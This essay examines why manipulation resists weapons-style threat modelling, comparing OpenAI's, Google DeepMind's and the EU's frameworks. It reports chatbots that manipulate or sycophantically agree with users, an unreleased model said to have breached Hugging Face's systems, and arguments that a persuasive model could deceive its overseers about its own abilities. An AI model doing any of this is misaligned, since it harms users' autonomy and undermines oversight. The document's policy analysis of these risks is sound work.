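# Why diffuse harms such as manipulation resist threat modelling built for weapons

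## How threat modelling works for weapons, and what makes a harm diffuse

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish rules for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to release without extra protection. These rules are based on threat modelling, which means writing down who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI model contributes to each step. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published such rules by December 2025. Their most common threat models cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, meaning influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning.

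Four documents matter most for how developers handle threat modelling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise those rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) centres on capability thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The fourth document is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which its drafters describe on artificialintelligenceact.eu as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. It commits signatories to assess four risks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists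 them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

### From actor to safeguard

Threat modelling for weapons starts from a disaster and works backwards to the model. An assessor names an actor, writes a scenario in which that actor causes the disaster, identifies the step where the actor would most likely fail, and asks what ability would get the actor past it. The developer then tests the model for that ability, sets a threshold, and puts safeguards in place before publicly releasing a model that exceeds it. Google DeepMind derives its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) this way, by tracing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to complete them. The disaster has to be specific. Meta, in a definition that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers'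 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat modelling as working out how different actors could use frontier AI "to produce specific – and in this instance catastrophic – outcomes".

A threat model for a biological attack might describe a small group, with some scientific schooling but no experience of dangerous pathogens, that obtains an agent, produces it and releases it. Lack of expertise, rather than lack of motive, holds such a group back. Google DeepMind gave this usual explanation in its first framework, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which said that many biological threats were beyond non-experts because they did not know how to acquire and misuse the agents. The capability to look for is therefore specialist-level advice, including help when an attempt goes wrong. OpenAI uses roughly that description for the middle of its three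 CBRN tiers.

A difficult step matters to a threat model only if an AI model could make it easier. OpenAI notes in the same document that building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment as well as knowledge, much of it classified. Nuclear weapons are a useful contrast because a model's advice, however good, does not supply the fissile material.

The test then has to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with the tools available without it. The direct way is a trial in which some novices work with the model and others work with ordinary tools. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, METR reports, alongside automated tests of the model's biological knowledge. In simplified form, the result feeds into a product:

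added expected harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × loss per success

Few people attempt biological attacks, but each success would cause enormous loss, so even a modest change in the chance of success can matter. Nobody has precise values for these three quantities, but specialists can debate each one separately.

The threshold is the point at which the uplift becomes unacceptable without protection. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings, because a model might otherwise cross a CCL unnoticed between rounds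 of testing. Safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a private copy. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and verifying users, limit what people can do with the model the company offers.

The question is narrow enough that new evidence can change the answer. In August 2024 METR wrote that language models offered no substantial improvement over a search engine for making a biological weapon. The December 2025 edition cites OpenAI's finding that models such as deep research, before safeguards, were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices". Weapons suit this method well, but even there much still depends on judgement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for leaving unclear whether a threshold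 concerns a novice or an expert, and Anthropic conceded in an early version of its policy that the evaluations were fundamentally difficult and that people disagreed about the threat models.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) sort influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion gives the target an incentive too strong to refuse, such as an imminent threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is any attempt to change belief or behaviour that the target can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulative persuasion exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception,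 which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

Suppose a man wants his sister to get vaccinated. He could try four approaches, and any of them might work. If he shows her the trial results, he persuades her rationally. If he works on her fear of leaving her children without a mother until she can no longer weigh the results, he manipulates her, even though he tells her nothing false. If he invents a trial, he deceives her, and if he threatens to throw her out of the house, he coerces her.

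Real conversations mix these. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of this vocabulary but puts more weight on purpose, describing manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. That description is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can tell its purposes, if it has any, from a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition of manipulative outputs avoids this problem because it depends on what an output is likely to do and by what means. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues also rely on visible evidence, counting manipulative cues in the model's text.

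Both groups separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative method itself, which fails to respect a person's ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, this is an outcome harm without a process harm. If a chatbot frightens someone into giving up smoking, that person has suffered a process harm but is probably better off. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change goes against the person's interests.

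The choice between process harm and outcome harm has practical consequences. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which is a test of outcomes. Before release, however, a developer can observe what a model writes much more easily than how it will affect readers. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure propensity (how often a model uses manipulative techniques) as a stand-in for process harm, and efficacy (how far it changes people's beliefs or behaviour) as a stand-in for outcome harm.

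Efficacy alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because both rely on almost the same skills. A health campaigner and a fraudster both have to find out what worries a listener, win her trust, put the case in her own terms and answer her objections. El-Sayed and colleagues note that trust and rapport leave people more receptive to rational arguments but also easier to manipulate, and that personalisation can also help or harm. A model can use a user's history of burnout to give him apt reasons to take a break from work, or use his tendency towards anxiety to frighten him more effectively. Sometimes the text contains no clue at all, since a letter recommending a pension fund can read the same whether or not the fund exists.

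Biology has this problem too, and OpenAI mentions discoveries and cures alongside weapons. But a developer can withhold detailed instructions for producing a known pathogen and inconvenience few legitimate users, whereas withholding clear, friendly, well-targeted argument would ruin the model as a tutor or a health coach. Examining how the model persuades partly distinguishes manipulation from legitimate argument, since threats, false claims of expertise and attempts to isolate a user from friends often show in the text, but it helps less with the pension letter.

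### Where manipulation departs from the weapons case

The chain from actor to safeguard works best when there is an identifiable actor, a recognisable event, an ability few people have, a loss that can be counted and a baseline for what would happen without AI. A diffuse harm lacks most of these. It falls on many people or builds up over a long time, it has several interacting causes, and no single event marks it. Manipulation is not always diffuse. If a chatbot talks one user into attacking someone, there is a victim, a date and a transcript. But much of the concern about manipulation is about slight influence on very many people.

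Google DeepMind treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also classes manipulation as malicious use, and has a separate category for societal harms that come from widespread deployment. This classification suits an influence operation run by a government, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that chatbots can persuade people without being designed to. They also cite research in which larger models were more likely to agree with users, even when the users were wrong. If a person's mistaken belief hardens over months of conversation with a chatbot that agrees with them, there is no attacker, and an assessor would struggle to name the threat actor that a threat model starts with.

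A diffuse harm may also have no single event to look for. OpenAI's systemic risks include those in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". Persuasion over long conversations can happen in steps too small for the user to notice. The influences on an election have no specific date. A voter who changes her mind in the last month may have talked to a chatbot, watched the news and argued with her brother, and she may not know which of them persuaded her.

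Perhaps the deepest difference is that few people can make a biological weapon, whereas advertisers, preachers and salesmen persuade for a living. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in an extract on barnoldlaw (2026), states that AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. A propagandist could already hire writers that good, so he gains labour rather than skill, since one AI model can hold more conversations than any staff he could pay. A threat model could treat labour as the bottleneck, and for some campaigns it should. Cost and reach would then matter more than how persuasive the AI model is in one conversation, so a test of that persuasiveness would measure the wrong thing.

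The loss is hard to count because it consists of many small losses instead of one large one. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users steers one in a hundred of them into a financial decision that costs $1,000. The total is $1 billion, the sum in OpenAI's definition, without any single incident. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. The total depends heavily on the one-in-a-hundred rate, which is difficult to establish. If 10 percent of people would have made a bad decision of this kind anyway, an experiment would need roughly 15,000 people in each of two groups to distinguish a rise to 11 percent from chance by the usual statistical standards. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people across all nine of their studies. Lost autonomy and weakened trust are harder still to count because they have no agreed unit.

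Assessors also need a baseline against which to measure added harm. For biology, OpenAI can use what a novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns against the easier option of comparing each new model with earlier AI, because each step may then look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Google DeepMind therefore measures added harm against a world without generative AI, for both manipulation and weapons. But that world already contained advertising, partisan news and recommendation feeds, and an assessor has to decide which of them to compare the model with. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group static information cards that favoured one side, so their results show what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided written information. Comparing the same model with a paid human canvasser could lead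 to a different conclusion.

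## Deciding whether a harm belongs in the framework

A company has to decide whether to assess manipulation at all before it chooses a baseline, and that decision affects how it responds to a worrying test result. In August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and kept many research jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. Under the framework, a worrying test result on manipulation would have triggered none of these measures, because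 OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework sixteen months earlier.

### From tripwires to criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included persuasion from the start, as one of four tracked categories of risk alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to set off. On that reasoning, persuasion could belong in the framework as a step towards a catastrophe, as when a model tricks an employee into handing over a password, so OpenAI placed its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion.

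OpenAI also worried that a model could produce persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. The company graded each category from low to critical and promised not to release a model that still scored "high" in any of them after safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the tripwires with an entry test. It now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, based partly on a Meta framework. Manipulation meets two of the criteria, fails one on present evidence, and arguably meets the other two.

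| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, which frontier AI enables | Passes |
| Measurable | Tests, existing or feasible, of capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm | Fails for now |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Arguable |
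| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale, at that cost or through that actor with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI | Passes, if the assessor specifies scale and cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel immediately, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Rarely instantaneous; arguably irremediable |

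It is easy to describe a plausible path from manipulation to thousands of deaths. During an epidemic, a hostile government could use a model to hold private conversations with millions of people, leading a large minority of them to refuse a vaccine and thousands to die as a result. OpenAI requires only an identifiable path and sets no minimum probability, so manipulation qualifies. The case is weaker for the slower kind of harm, in which a chatbot agrees with people until their mistaken beliefs harden, because the steps from there to thousands of deaths are much vaguer.

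Manipulation fails the measurement criterion. OpenAI requires a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. Its biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory, so a good score is directly relevant to something an attacker must do. Researchers can measure persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues did, and OpenAI used to assess models for it before release. But a shift of a few points on a questionnaire is much further from a lost election or a worse epidemic, and nobody has shown that one predicts the other.

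Manipulation can meet the net-new criterion even though propaganda is ancient, because OpenAI's wording allows an outcome to be new in its scale, its cost or the actor who achieves it. In 2021, a large state could already sway foreign voters by paying thousands of people, but five people with a small budget could not have held a separate, tailored conversation with each of ten million voters. Manipulation passes if the assessor describes the second outcome, but fails if the description is only "foreign propaganda influences an election". The assessor therefore has to specify the actor, scale and cost before anyone applies the test.

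The last criterion concerns when the harm begins. OpenAI asks whether people feel the severe harm immediately once the outcome is "realized", but does not specify which event counts as the outcome. If the outcome is a change of belief in millions of people, the deaths come months later and somebody may still prevent them. If it is the worse epidemic, people are already dying. Either way, the persuasion takes time, so the case for including manipulation depends mostly on whether anyone can repair the damage.

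The evidence is mixed on whether harm from manipulation can be undone. The winner of a manipulated election may hold office for years, but beliefs can change back. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not require certainty that the harm would be permanent when it justified tracking AI self-improvement, partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable". By that standard, there is a fair case for tracking persuasion too.

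### How definitions of severe harm filter

The severity of manipulation is arguable because it depends on which harms the definition of catastrophe counts. In 2023 OpenAI called a risk catastrophic if it could kill or severely harm "many individuals", or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2025 version keeps the economic threshold and replaces "many" with thousands. Under both definitions, a stolen election or a public that no longer trusts any source of news doesn't count unless it leads to injuries, deaths or economic losses. Yet the persuasion category rested partly on these excluded harms from the beginning, because OpenAI justified its upper levels in 2023 by pointing to elections and the control of nation-states.

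The threshold is also very high for harms that consist of small losses. "Hundreds of billions" must mean at least $200 billion, which is 200 times the total that the imagined assistant's steering cost its users. To reach $200 billion, an assistant with a billion users would have to cost one in ten of them $2,000 each. That is conceivable, but no experiment has shown an effect close to that size.

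OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets the figures far lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But it requires the deaths or losses to arise from a single incident, a condition the Preparedness Framework does not contain. That condition can exclude diffuse harms that the lower figures ought otherwise to let in.

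Suppose a chatbot persuades people with a chronic illness to stop taking their medicine, and 500 of them die over a year in different parts of the country. A bomb that kills 51 people meets the test in the governance framework, but these 500 deaths do not, because each is a separate event and the assessor may not add them together. The Preparedness Framework allows the assessor to add them together, but 500 is too few because its definition starts at thousands.

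The single-incident condition is sensible because, without something like it, a law about catastrophes would also apply to the ordinary accidents of every mass-market product, which other laws already cover. A product with a billion users would reach 50 deaths if it contributed to one death for every 20 million users, and cars and painkillers do worse than that. The condition works less well when one decision affects every user. If a company ships an update that makes its chatbot encourage users' delusions, a lawyer might argue that the release was the incident, and OpenAI's wording does not settle whether it was. Legislators could avoid this argument by keeping the low threshold for single events and setting a higher one for harm that accumulates over a year.

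OpenAI introduces the 50 deaths and the $1 billion with the word "including", so its definition is not limited to them. The same document covers systemic risks under the EU AI Act, and a harm can qualify as one of these even if it does not come from a single incident.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In its one-paragraph published explanation, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges of AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion. It referred to its definition of severe harm but did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

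OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists where the company would handle persuasion instead: the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also pointed to its work with C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

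These measures cover part of the problem. A record of origin can expose a fake video, but it does little about a chatbot whose user already knows it is a machine. Restrictions on campaigning would not obviously cover the vaccine example, and no rule for users can stop a model from manipulating someone when nobody asked it to. OpenAI's continuing research on the persuasive and "relational" abilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being, comes closer to addressing that last case. But none of this work sets a level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

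OpenAI kept part of the old category under other names. Alongside the tracked categories, it created research categories for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. One of these, long-range autonomy, includes successful social engineering by a model acting without human direction, and another, undermining safeguards, includes deception. OpenAI therefore still studies persuasion as something an autonomous model might use against its overseers or its targets, but it dropped persuasion of the public.

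OpenAI's omission of persuasion from its research categories is harder to defend than its removal of persuasion from the tracked ones. A capability belongs in the research categories if it has "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm" and does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model further, advance the science of measuring the capability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Manipulation needed this work. Difficulty of study was not a reason to exclude it, because OpenAI made nuclear and radiological threats a research category while conceding that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Leaving persuasion out makes sense only if it has no real potential even to contribute to severe harm, and OpenAI gave no argument for that.

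Goldman and Kahn collected reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue, though he offered no evidence. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. She may well be right, but OpenAI designed the framework to leave out harm on that scale. She is objecting to how high OpenAI set the threshold for inclusion, and her objection would stand even if OpenAI had applied its own criteria perfectly.

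Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The 2023 scale gives her worry some support. Its "medium" level of persuasion meant roughly the skill of ordinary human writing, which AI text has since matched in experiments, and its "high" level would have blocked a release. OpenAI therefore gave up the commitment when only one level separated models of that skill from a ban on release, though this does not prove a motive.

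An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk of a chemical or biological attack. Both points are fair and bear on whether persuasion should control a release decision, but they don't weaken the case for researching it.

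### Whether people can undo successful persuasion

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook". The 2023 framework had covered the possibility of a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. He argued that no response from society could cope with such a model, even if people knew about it and tried to prepare.

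Mowshowitz concluded that the only technical ground for the exclusion was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He conceded that it is reasonable to leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he objected that persuasion can prevent its own correction, because once it has worked, the people who would need to reverse it no longer want to. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not especially persuasive.

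If a model persuades the members of a pension scheme to move their savings into a fraudulent fund, a regulator who discovers the fraud can warn them, and most will try to get their money out. But if the model has also convinced them that the regulator is corrupt, they will see the warning as further proof of corruption and may defend the fund against the people trying to help them. Manipulation can therefore stop people from recognising a harm, whereas a pathogen that overwhelms a health service still leaves doctors able to see that their patients are ill.

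How far this argument applies depends on how many people the model persuades, and which ones. If it persuades a third of the public, then courts, journalists, rival politicians and the other two-thirds can still respond, some with persuasive AI models of their own. They lose that ability only when the persuaded include most of those with the power to act. Mowshowitz thinks the trouble starts well before a model can convince almost anyone. This seems right for small groups such as a company's board or a safety team, where a few conversations might be enough. There is no evidence that models can persuade people on anything close to the scale needed for a whole country. His argument is a strong reason to study the capability early, but a weaker reason to treat current models as if they already had it.

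There are good reasons for the criteria. A rule that can stop a release occupies testers and delays products, and it is worth having only if the company will sometimes obey it. OpenAI said it set a high bar to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their magnitude, and it noted that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The rule also needs a test that people trust. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company can pass every model it builds and publish the result as reassurance. Caution before release is also most valuable when nobody can repair the damage later. If a harm grows slowly, a company can release the model, watch what happens and change course.

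That final argument depends on how quickly somebody notices. In simplified form:

harm before correction = harm per week × weeks until someone notices and acts

If a manipulative habit in a model costs its users $20 million a week and the company corrects it after ten weeks, the loss is $200 million. If nobody notices for two years, the loss passes $2 billion, even though the company could have corrected the habit at any time. People tend to notice diffuse harms late because no single event reveals them. This objection is more modest than Mowshowitz's and does not assume a model with superhuman charm. An assessor who calls a harm remediable should therefore be able to say who would detect it, and how soon.

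Mowshowitz also disliked the demand for a named causal path. He thinks defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed to fail. The 2023 framework included a standing search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophes that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version provides for updating the tracked categories from time to time, or when OpenAI learns something significant. Some demand for a causal path is hard to avoid, because nobody can test a model for a danger they can't describe. But it favours harms that resemble past disasters, which gives OpenAI a further reason to keep a research list for other harms.

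### The opposite choice at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Most other developers had never included persuasion in their frameworks. Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI's 2023 framework for covering it when other laboratories' equivalent documents did not, so OpenAI's change in April 2025 moved it towards the rest of the industry. Anthropic was still among the developers that did not include persuasion in METR's December 2025 count.

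Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Its method is to identify a foreseeable path to severe harm and the capabilities that path would need. This resembles OpenAI's first and third criteria, but doesn't separately require the harm to be immediate or irremediable. Google DeepMind also treated manipulation as misuse, which made the category easier to manage but fits poorly with harm that has no attacker. The two companies had much the same evidence about persuasion, but reached opposite decisions because they had set different criteria for including a harm.

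The EU requires every signatory of its Code of Practice to assess four systemic risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore cannot decide to leave manipulation out on the ground that its effects are gradual or that good tests do not exist.

When a framework uses a fixed list of harms, the argument over which harms to include takes place while the list is being drafted. When the third draft of the Code appeared in early 2025, some Members of the European Parliament objected that it made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. According to Goldman and Kahn, the complaint was that developers had been required to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and the draft made these tests something they might merely consider.

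The legislators had reason to worry, because a company under pressure to release a model is likely to skip an optional assessment. The final list meets their objection in part. It covers damage to democracy caused by manipulation, but its four risks do not include risks to rights that arise in other ways, such as discrimination. The drafters could oblige companies to assess a harm but could not supply a method for doing it, and OpenAI's response to the Code shows how much discretion that leaves companies.

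### A return without tiers

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents on 28 May 2026, when the company published the Frontier Governance Framework. The document is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the EU Code, and it covers the Code's four risks. Following the Code is the most likely reason for the return, since OpenAI did not announce any change of mind about the five criteria. The company describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which have an organiser. A chatbot that gradually confirms a lonely user's false beliefs would not easily fit this description.

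OpenAI does not treat the four risks equally. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and sets out three capability tiers for each. For manipulation, it says that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach, and suggests that monitoring after release may suit the risk better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also writes in the manipulation section that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it describes no tier there.

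OpenAI attributes its lack of manipulation tiers to the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk area. The term may be new in European regulation, but OpenAI published four levels of persuasion in December 2023. Uncertainty also did not stop it from publishing its loss-of-control tiers, most of which it calls exploratory. The omission matters because OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and manipulation has none to review.

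OpenAI now has two documents, each with its own list. When it announced the newer one, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. That framework still leaves out persuasion.

In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the older document because models were approaching critical thresholds that mostly date from 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI promised a framework that would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but gave no date and did not mention manipulation. The events that prompted the announcement all concerned cyberattacks and control of the models. No replacement appears to have been published by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists an updated Model Spec among its entries for 7 October to 9 November 2026, but no new Preparedness Framework.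 The five criteria of April 2025 are therefore the latest public account of how OpenAI decides which capabilities to track.

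## Tracing the path from model to harm

Once a developer agrees to assess a harm, it has to describe how its model could cause it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) does this for both cyberattacks and manipulation, so readers can compare the two descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro was the company's newest frontier model at the time.

### A cyberattack in seven stages

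Google DeepMind began with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage, attacks on critical national infrastructure and worms. It divided each attack into seven stages. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious program (weaponisation), gets it to the victim (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), gains lasting access (installation), controls the program remotely (command and control), and finally steals, encrypts or destroys what they were after (actions on objectives).

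For each case, one or two specialists estimated what every stage had cost the attacker. The company then estimated how much of the stage AI could foreseeably automate. In simplified form, and treating the AI's own work as free:

cost of the attack with AI = sum over the stages of cost of the stage × (1 − share AI can automate)

Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $600,000 for exploitation and $100,000 for reconnaissance. A model that does 90 percent of the reconnaissance saves the attacker $90,000, while a model that does half of the exploitation saves $300,000. The developer should therefore test exploitation most carefully, even if its model is much better at reconnaissance. Exploitation is the bottleneck, and it is also a definite task that a tester can give a model and mark as done or not done.

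The method comes from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. To find the bottlenecks, they combined detailed timelines of past breaches with a survey in which experts estimated the relative cost of each stage. They selected 50 challenges that each tested one or more bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker model than Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of them. It succeeded 40 percent of the time at staying hidden but only about 6 percent of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. Security teams can use such results because they suggest which part of an attack will get cheaper first.

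Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. But each challenge tests a separate skill, and an attacker has to complete every stage in order. Google DeepMind therefore tested the model on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model finished none of them, and the company concluded that it was still below the Critical Capability Level. These scores are a year old and cyber capability has grown quickly since, but the same reasoning would apply to a stronger model.

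Rodriguez and colleagues concede that estimating the resources needed for each stage of an attack is "subjective and context-dependent". One or two experts per case are also too few to show how much experts disagree. Even if an attack takes fewer resources, the number of additional attacks can't be predicted from that alone, since it depends on who wants to carry them out and how much defenders improve. Google DeepMind publishes neither the names of the attacks it studied nor its resource estimates. Still, evidence from real attacks could correct a mistaken estimate. If investigators found that a gang had spent two weeks on a stage that the experts had expected to take six months, the company would have to change the estimate and might have to change the test.

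### The manipulation model beside it

In the same report, Google DeepMind spends two short paragraphs on its threat model for manipulation. It starts from the harms that El-Sayed and colleagues classified, which range from financial loss to damage to democracy. Because its framework is about capabilities, it considers only outcome harms and excludes process harms, the wrong done by the manipulative method itself. Among the outcome harms, it concentrates on high-risk domains that its own experts judged "least remote".

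Both choices are reasonable. A framework about capability has to cover what manipulation can achieve, and a company that can't study every harm may as well start with the most likely. But Google DeepMind kept only the outcome harms from El-Sayed and colleagues' classification, which makes the path from model to harm much harder to trace. El-Sayed and colleagues had concentrated on process harms partly because outcomes can involve "more confounding causal variables". They also called outcome harm "highly contextual", because the same advice can help one person and hurt another.

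A classification of harms also leaves out part of the path from model to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe the beginning in some detail, linking features of a model, such as flattery or memory of what the user has said, to ways of persuading, such as building rapport or personalising a message. They also list the harms that might come at the end. An assessor still has to work out who uses the model on whom, how many people change their minds, what those people then do, and how their actions add up to severe harm.

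| Link in the path | Cyberattack | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | More than ten high-impact attacks | None given |
| Setting | Named types of attack, such as ransomware | Unnamed "high-risk domains" |
| Stages | Seven | None, beyond "interactions with the model" |
| Difficulty of each stage | Cost estimates from one or two experts per case | None given |
| What AI adds | Estimated share of each stage that AI could automate | Change in beliefs and behaviour, compared with material that uses no AI |
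| From success to severe harm | Damage seen in past attacks | Assumed, in the words "reasonably resulting in" |

A speculator who has bet that a bank's shares will fall could use a model to persuade the bank's depositors, in private conversations, that it is about to collapse. If enough of them withdraw their money at once, the bank really will collapse, and other banks may follow. To trace this path, an assessor would need to know how the speculator gets depositors to talk to his chatbot, what fraction of them believe it, what fraction of the believers withdraw their money, how many withdrawals set off a general run, and whether the central bank steps in before the bank fails.

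Google DeepMind measures how far a conversation changes people's opinions, and whether they will then donate to a cause or sign a petition. These measurements are relevant to how many depositors would believe the chatbot and, less directly, to how many would act on what it told them. The company publishes nothing on how the speculator would reach depositors, how a run would spread or how the authorities would respond, or on the equivalent steps in any other domain.

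Google DeepMind may have worked out more than it has published. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, the company says it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk domains, including manipulation. The unnamed domains may also overlap with the three that Akbulut and colleagues studied, which were public policy, finance and health. Secrecy is clearly justified in biology, where a detailed scenario might help an attacker. It is harder to justify for manipulation, because a speculator would learn little from a scenario in which depositors panic. Without the scenarios, outsiders can't tell whether the company is testing the right ability.

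### Why the missing links are hard to fill

A path from model to harm can be traceable even when it depends on persuasion. Phishing, one of the seven kinds of attack that Rodriguez and colleagues chose, works by deceiving people. A fraudster who poses as a supplier to get a false invoice paid needs only a convincing message and a clerk who believes it, and the company's bank statement will show the loss.

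Fraud is easier to test for the same reason. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models' answers to a would-be fraudster with the results of a basic internet search. Most answers were refusals or general information that added no risk beyond such a search. Only 5 to 7 percent looked ready to use or contained specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) with weakened or missing safeguards. Harm is much harder to trace when it depends on what many people do after the conversation ends.

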